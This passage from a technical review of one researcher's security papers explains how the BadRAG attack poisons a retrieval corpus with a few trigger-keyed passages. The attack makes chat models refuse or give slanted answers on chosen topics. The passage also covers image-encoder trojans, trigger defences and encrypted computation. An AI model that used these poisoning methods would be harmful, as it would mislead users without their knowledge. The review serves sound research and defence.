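For ordinary questions, the rate never exceeded 0.21%. The abstract gives only the 98.2% figure, for Contriever on Natural Questions. With DPR on the same questions, the attack failed about six times out of seven. The attack is more likely to succeed when the system fetches more passages. With 50 passages per question, at least one was poisoned for 91.4% of triggered SQuAD questions, even with DPR.

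The abstract also says that the ten passages make up 0.04% of the corpus. That is correct for SQuAD, which has 23,215 passages, but Natural Questions has 2.6 million, so the share there is about 0.0004%. The attack therefore worked with a share about a hundred times smaller than the abstract suggests, which makes the headline result stronger. But the triggered questions in these tests were existing questions with a keyword inserted at random, and the attack may work differently on real questions about a topic.

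#### Refusals and slanted answers

The language model may ignore a poisoned passage even after it is retrieved. To produce refusals, BadRAG exploits the model's safety training with a passage that makes the model treat the retrieved material as something it should not discuss. On Natural Questions, GPT-4's refusal rate rose from 0.01% to 74.6%, and its accuracy fell from 92.6% to 19.1%. Claude 3 Opus refused 99.5% of the time and Llama 2 82.9%. With a plain instruction to ignore the context, GPT-4 refused only 2.4% of the time. Xue and colleagues attribute Claude's higher rate to stricter safety training, which would mean that this attack works better on more cautious models. Three models are too few to establish that, and all three are now old.

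These refusal rates probably come from tests with Contriever, although the paper doesn't say so. Neither of the other retrievers fetched poisoned passages for Natural Questions often enough to make Claude refuse 99.5% of the time.

To slant answers, the attacker uses material that is true but one-sided. Ten poisoned passages raised the share of GPT-4's answers that were negative from 0.22% to 72% for questions about Donald Trump, from 3.0% to 79.2% for TikTok, and from zero to 29.7% for Chinese people. The attack also raised the share of positive answers about Trump from 65.5% to 94.8%. ChatGPT's rating of the quality of the negative answers about Trump fell only from 7.56 to 7.31 out of ten, so a user would have little reason to suspect anything.

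ChatGPT also judged the sentiment, on a scale from −5 to +5, and any score below zero counted as negative. The figure of 72% therefore includes mildly critical answers as well as hostile ones. It also partly reflects the design of RAG, since a system that is supposed to rely on its sources will repeat their slant. BadRAG adds control over which questions retrieve the slanted sources.

#### White-box access to the retriever

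BadRAG assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the language model but has white-box access to the retriever. Xue and colleagues defend this assumption on the grounds that retrievers such as Contriever are free to download and easy to plug into popular RAG software. An attacker could tailor passages to one of these retrievers, post them online and wait for someone to use that retriever with a document store that includes them.

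This is plausible for small projects built from free parts. It is less plausible for a company that uses a private retriever or has retrained one on its own documents, because the attacker couldn't compute the similarity scores the method needs. The results for DPR show that even white-box access doesn't guarantee success. An operator might therefore reduce the risk considerably by choosing a different retriever, although the paper doesn't explain why Contriever is so much more vulnerable.

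The paper reports that two existing checks, one for unusually long vectors and one for unnatural text, have difficulty detecting its poisoned passages. It suggests a different defence, hiding one word of the question at a time to see whether the similarity score drops sharply. Hiding a one-word trigger breaks the link to the poisoned passage. A two-word trigger often survives this test, and hiding more words at once makes ordinary questions look suspicious too, so a defender would need to know the trigger's length to set the test correctly.

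### PoisonedRAG and later work

The best-known attack of this kind is *PoisonedRAG*, by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), which was already online as a preprint when BadRAG appeared. It ties each poisoned passage to a particular question and a false answer. In BadRAG's example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the planted answer is Tim Cook. BadRAG can bias or block responses on a whole topic, including to open-ended requests such as an analysis of a politician's immigration policy, but it can't dictate a specific answer.

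Xue and colleagues also argue that PoisonedRAG fails when a user rewords the question. They give no measurements for this, and a reworded question might well fetch the same passage, because retrievers compare meanings more than exact wording.

*PoisonedRAG* appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. Xue's CV still listed *BadRAG* as under review that October, sixteen months after it went online, and *RADAR* cited it as a preprint in May 2026. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) began its literature search from four named papers, including *PoisonedRAG* but not *BadRAG*.

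Researchers have since begun to compare such attacks under common conditions. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences on five question-answering datasets and ten variants of them in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) examined 432 configurations of a RAG system in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*. Because BadRAG's results depend heavily on the retriever, tests across many configurations are more informative than a single success rate.

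Xian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains*, found that the difference between a question's vector and a poisoned document's vector tends to follow a pattern. They used this pattern to build a detector and report excellent detection rates in nearly all their tests. The detector might work on BadRAG's passages, which also depend on high similarity to chosen questions, but the pattern could differ because those passages are similar to a whole topic.

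Defences published in 2026 include RADAR and *PRA-RAG*, which combines information from several retrieved passages in a way meant to guarantee robustness. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) examines layered defences. Combining passages could help against BadRAG when the system retrieves several at once. BadRAG's retrieval figures count a success if at least one retrieved passage is poisoned, so the rest may be genuine.

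All three papers and the benchmark *RAGStress* cite BadRAG, but it is unclear whether any of them ran the attack, or whether it was among the 13 attacks in the 2025 benchmark. Without a confirmed independent test, the evidence for BadRAG's success rates comes from the authors' own experiments.

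## Defences and computation on encrypted data, 2022 to 2026

Most of the attack papers end with a suggested defence, such as *TrojLLM*'s untested idea of deleting words from a suspicious prompt. Xue has also co-written two papers devoted to defence, one on removing trojans from image models and the other on protecting text classifiers against universal triggers.

### ESTAS: a trojan in an image encoder

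An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, so that similar pictures get similar vectors. Self-supervised learning trains the encoder without labels. It makes two altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring, and adjusts the encoder until both copies get nearly the same vector. Other people can then download the encoder and train a small classifier on top of it with few labelled pictures. A trojan in the encoder carries over to their classifiers.

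Xue and Lou described such a trojan in *ESTAS* (2022), two months before Xue's doctorate began. The attacker trains and publishes the encoder. During training, ESTAS makes a third copy of each picture, adds a small coloured square as the trigger, and pulls that copy's vector towards the vector of a single picture from the target class, such as "toy terrier". A classifier that uses the encoder then labels almost any picture with the square as a toy terrier.

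Earlier attacks added the trigger before cropping and recolouring the pictures, which could damage it. ESTAS adds it afterwards, so the encoder learns the trigger as it will appear in use. On ImageNet-100, a set of pictures in 100 classes, this change raised the ASR from 91.2% to 98.5%. An older attack, SSL-Backdoor, reached 33.2% and required the attacker to find 1,270 pictures of the target class in an unlabelled collection. However, SSL-Backdoor only poisons the data, while the ESTAS attacker controls the whole training process.

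According to its abstract, ESTAS "stably" achieves an attack success rate above 99%, but in the main comparison it does so on only one of three datasets. With a different training method, MoCo v2, its average success rate on ImageNet-100 was 90.7%.

### SSL-Cleanse: detection without labels

For each class, many trojan detectors look for the smallest change that moves other inputs into it. A trojan's target class needs an unusually small change because the trigger works as a shortcut. An encoder has no classes, so *SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) creates substitutes for them.

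In SSL-Cleanse, the defender runs some unlabelled pictures through the encoder and groups the resulting vectors into clusters by similarity. A standard method for choosing the number of clusters found only 20 in ImageNet-100. SSL-Cleanse averages that method's scores over neighbouring values, which gave the correct number, 100. For each cluster, it reconstructs a pattern that makes pictures from other clusters resemble those in the cluster. It searches for both small patterns and faint ones, since some triggers are patches and others are spread thinly over the whole picture.

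Finally, it checks whether any cluster's pattern is much smaller or fainter than the rest, using this score:

M = |x − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

Here *x* is the size of the cluster's pattern, and MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. A small pattern with a score above 2 counts as a trigger. If the median size is 100 pixels and the MAD is 10, a 60-pixel pattern scores 40 / 14.8, or about 2.7, so the defender treats the encoder as trojaned.

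Zheng and colleagues tested 1,200 encoders, half of them with trojans, and classified 81.3% correctly. Their counts imply that the detector missed a quarter of the trojans and raised a false alarm for about one clean encoder in eight. The false alarms would be a problem on a public site where trojans are rare. If one encoder in a hundred had a trojan, the detector would raise about 16 false alarms for every trojan it caught.

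To remove a trojan, SSL-Cleanse retrains the encoder to give a picture the same vector with or without the reconstructed trigger. On ImageNet-100, this lowered the ASR from between 32% and 45% to an average of 0.3%, and reduced accuracy by 0.3 to 1.9 points. Removal is therefore much more reliable than detection, but it needs the trigger that the detector reconstructs, so it can't remove trojans that the detector misses.

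Zheng and colleagues test SSL-Cleanse against SSL-Backdoor and CTRL, two attacks that only poison the training data. They exclude attackers who control the training, so they don't show whether SSL-Cleanse would catch ESTAS. It might, since ESTAS also uses a small patch that pulls pictures towards one class.

### CR-UTP: a certified defence against universal triggers

Defences that stop known triggers may fail against new ones, so *CR-UTP* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2024) aims for a *certified* guarantee. A certificate for a particular review means that an attacker who changes up to a set number of words can't change the review's label, whichever words they choose. The guarantee holds with a high probability that the defender sets, and some reviews don't qualify for a certificate.

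The method hides a random selection of words, asks the model for a label, and repeats this many times with different words hidden. The most common label wins. If the trigger is hidden in most of the copies, it can't decide the vote. Lou and colleagues assume the worst, that the attack succeeds in every copy where any trigger word remains visible. With *p* as the share of words hidden and *r* as the number of words in the trigger, the defence then needs:

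pʳ > 0.5

The defence must hide more than 50% of the words to stop a one-word trigger, 71% for a two-word trigger and 79% for a three-word trigger. The main experiments use 70%, which is slightly too low for two words because both are hidden in only about 49% of the copies (0.7²). Even with a one-word trigger, the attacker wins 30% of the copies under this assumption, so the model has to label more than 71% of the others correctly to win the vote, which is difficult when a 20-word review has only six words left.

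CR-UTP therefore searches for prompts that work well on incomplete text. It reuses much of *TrojLLM*'s search, including the small model that generates prompts and the reward for correct labels. It adds a second reward for prompts whose answers on masked text match the original prompt's answers on the full text. For each masked copy, it takes a vote among the five best prompts' answers, then combines the results across copies with another vote.

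The next table shows the results for RoBERTa-large against *TrojLLM*'s triggers. "Masking only" uses random masking without the improved prompts.

| Dataset | ACC, no defence | ACC, CR-UTP | ASR, no defence | ASR, masking only | ASR, CR-UTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 92.7% | 85.7% | 91.9% | 85.3% | 50.6% |
| AG's News | 88.9% | 84.3% | 94.5% | 22.4% | 18.8% |
| Yelp | 95.4% | 85.6% | 87.9% | 58.3% | 20.1% |

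The defence lowers accuracy by five to ten points. On SST-2, the trigger still works about half the time. On AG's News, masking alone provides nearly all the protection, so the improved prompts matter mainly on the other two datasets. It is unclear how much accuracy they recover on SST-2, because the paper gives two figures for masking alone, 80.9% and 70.5%.

These percentages measure success against known triggers, not the share of reviews that were certified. Certifying one sentence took about eight seconds on one graphics card, which is too slow for a busy website.

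### The move towards private computation

None of the papers that Xue's homepage lists for 2025 and 2026 presents a new trojan attack on a language model, and all but one are about private computation. The exception is a study of watermarks, statistical patterns in a text that let software recognise it as machine-written. Most watermarking research uses English. In *Uncovering the Hidden Threat of Text Watermarking from Users with Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, Al Ghanim, Xue and colleagues (2025) tested four watermarking methods in four languages, including against users who translate a text to remove the watermark. They examined the quality of the watermarked text and whether the watermark remained detectable.

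The change of subject is less abrupt than the list suggests. Xue, Xu and colleagues were already studying encrypted neural networks in *Audit and Improve Robustness of Private Neural Networks on Encrypted Data* (2022), nine months before *TrojLLM* went online. *RobPI* (2026) presents the same attack and defence as the 2022 paper under new names, with the same main results, so the list partly reflects when papers got through review. Xue's later CV puts eleven papers under secure AI and nine under private computing, with *BadRAG* under both.

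### Fully homomorphic encryption and private inference

Suppose a hospital wants a company's model to check a retinal scan for diabetic eye disease, but can't reveal the scan. With fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), the hospital encrypts the scan, the company runs its model on the encrypted version, and the hospital decrypts the answer. For a computation *f* on the scan *x*, the company needs a matching computation *g* on encrypted data:

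f(x) = Dec(g(Enc(x)))

This is a form of *private inference*. The company doesn't see the scan, and the hospital doesn't see the model's parameters.

Modern FHE relies on a problem called learning with errors. In the equation *b* = *a*·*s* + *e*, an outsider who knows *a* and *b* can't feasibly recover the secret *s*, because the small random error *e* hides it. The errors grow as the computation proceeds, and decryption fails if they become too large, so long computations need a slow step that reduces them.

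Neural networks are also difficult to run on encrypted data because they combine multiplication with operations such as comparing a number with zero. Some types of FHE multiply quickly but are poorly suited to comparisons. Others encrypt each bit separately, which suits comparisons, but one such scheme takes about 30 seconds to multiply two 16-bit numbers. Xue's 2026 review of the field, which first appeared as *Measuring Computational Universality of Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025), sorts existing methods into ten approaches and finds that only three support both kinds of operation, all with significant overheads.

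Two of the other papers address practical problems with private computation. *CipherPrune* (2025) drops unimportant tokens while a language model processes private text, and runs up to 6.1 times faster than BOLT, an earlier system. *DataSeal* (2024) adds a few extra rows to the encrypted data so that a customer can check whether a cloud provider did the computation correctly.

### DictPFL: training together on encrypted gradients

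In federated learning, several hospitals train one model without pooling their patients' data. Each hospital trains on its own records and sends only its gradients to a server, which combines them. But an attacker with access to the server can sometimes reconstruct the training images from the gradients. Encrypting the gradients prevents this but requires sending ten to a thousand times as much data.

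An earlier system, FedML-HE, reduces computation by encrypting only the gradients it rates as most revealing. With 30% of the gradients unencrypted, an attack could reconstruct images with up to 23% similarity to the originals. *DictPFL* (Xue, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) encrypts everything the hospitals send, but has them send much less.

DictPFL writes each of the model's weight matrices as:

W = W₀ + D·T

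*W₀* is the original matrix and *D* is a small "dictionary" of columns that summarises it. Both stay fixed, and every hospital has a copy. Only *T*, which determines how to mix the dictionary's columns, changes during training. For a 768 by 768 matrix and a dictionary of four columns, *T* has 3,072 entries, 192 times fewer than the full matrix's 589,824. On retinal scans, four columns gave an accuracy of 82.0%, compared with 82.7% for training and encrypting the full model. Two columns gave only 74.3%.

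The hospitals also skip entries of *T* that have almost stopped changing. They all have to skip the same ones, because the server adds encrypted numbers position by position and can't see which entry each number belongs to. DictPFL chooses them using the combined gradients from earlier rounds, which every hospital already has. By default, it skips an entry if its gradient was among the smallest 70% in each of the last three rounds. The hospitals use a shared random seed to bring back skipped entries at random, along with their accumulated changes.

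The abstract reports 402 to 748 times less communication than full encryption and training that is 28 to 65 times faster. Compared with FedML-HE, it gives ranges of 51 to 155 times and 4 to 19 times. The appendix has results for two language models, TinyLlama on mathematics problems and BERT on news topics:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Data sent | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama | Full encryption | 45.9% | 30.0 TB | 214.2 hours |
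| TinyLlama | FedML-HE | 45.9% | 3.0 TB | 22.6 hours |
| TinyLlama | DictPFL | 45.9% | 0.3 TB | 1.3 hours |
| BERT | Full encryption | 91.4% | 137.2 GB | 342.6 minutes |
| BERT | FedML-HE | 91.4% | 13.7 GB | 32.8 minutes |
| BERT | DictPFL | 91.2% | 4.8 GB | 13.4 minutes |

DictPFL's savings in communication are well below the ranges given in the abstract. It sends about 100 times less data than full encryption for TinyLlama and 29 times less for BERT. Compared with FedML-HE, which leaves most of its gradients exposed, it sends 10 times less for TinyLlama and 3 times less for BERT. These gains are still large, and they come with almost no loss of accuracy.

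In a test on retinal scans, training with DictPFL took 385 seconds, compared with 258 seconds without encryption. This is consistent with the claim that DictPFL takes less than twice as long as unencrypted training. Secure Aggregation, an older method that reveals only the combined gradients to the server, took 363 seconds.

DictPFL protects against a server that follows the rules but tries to learn from what it receives. It doesn't address a dishonest hospital. The hospitals appear to share one key pair, so a hospital that gave the secret key to the server could expose all the others. A hospital could also try to plant a trojan through its gradients, and encryption would make that harder for the server to detect.

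### RobPI: malicious clients in private inference

A server that can't read its input can't check it for tampering. Most private-inference systems assume that the client follows the rules. In *RobPI*, Xue and colleagues consider a client who doesn't, such as someone trying to make an encrypted face-recognition system accept them as an administrator.

The attacker makes a small change to a picture, sends it in encrypted form and decrypts the returned scores. If the change moved the scores in the right direction, the attacker keeps it. Otherwise, they try the opposite change. They start with broad patterns across the picture, where changes tend to have more effect, then make smaller changes to finer detail.

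On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the attack produced the attacker's chosen label 94.2% of the time, with an average of 202 queries. The best earlier attack in the comparison succeeded 74.0% of the time with 302 queries. The new attack therefore used a third fewer queries, not the three to eight times fewer claimed in the abstract, though that figure may come from comparing the attacks at equal success rates. The 2022 preprint has the same table of results but reports a reduction of only 2.5 to 3 times.

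#### Noise in the answers

RobPI's defence adds random noise to the scores before returning them, so the attacker can't reliably tell whether a change helped. If a change really moves a score by *A* and the noise has standard deviation *σ*, the probability that the attacker sees movement in the wrong direction is:

S = ½ − ½ erf(|A| / 2σ)

The function *erf* rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. When *σ* is 0.1, a change of 0.05 misleads the attacker about 36% of the time. The same formula gives the risk to honest users, where *A* is now the gap between the two highest scores. On CIFAR-10 this gap is usually above 0.5, and at 0.5 the noise reverses the top two labels about once in 5,000 queries.

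Earlier defences added noise to the input instead. This works poorly in encrypted networks, which often replace comparisons with squaring. Squaring shrinks small numbers, so little of the noise reaches the output. RobPI also trains the model with varying amounts of noise to make it more tolerant of it.

The table shows how often attacks on CIFAR-10 failed. A targeted attack succeeds only if it produces a particular wrong label, while any wrong label counts as success for an untargeted attack.

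| Defence | Clean accuracy | Targeted attacks that failed | Untargeted attacks that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the input | 72.9% | 39.2% | 2.0% |
| Noise in the input and in training | 73.7% | 56.3% | 10.4% |
| Training on attack examples | 67.9% | 86.2% | 49.1% |
| RobPI, noise in the output | 74.1% | 88.0% | 56.2% |
| RobPI, with noise in training as well | 74.6% | 91.9% | 63.4% |

RobPI does best on all three measures, but more than a third of untargeted attacks still succeed. The 91.9% is the share of targeted attacks that failed, although the abstract describes it as a reduction in the attack success rate. The main tables also don't show the abstract's claim that attackers need over ten times as many queries, since the average number is about the same under every defence.

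An attacker can weaken the noise by sending the same picture several times and averaging the answers. With three repeats, the failure rate of targeted attacks fell from 91.9% to 83.5%. With five, it returned to 92.0%, because the attacker was limited to about 300 queries and the extra repeats left fewer for trying new changes. An attacker without that limit would probably do better, so a service using RobPI should also restrict how many queries each client can send.

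Xue and colleagues propose shifting the noise so that its average is no longer zero, which raised the attack's failure rate under averaging from 83.5% to 90.7%. It is unclear why this helps, because the attacker compares one score with another and a constant shift in both would cancel out.
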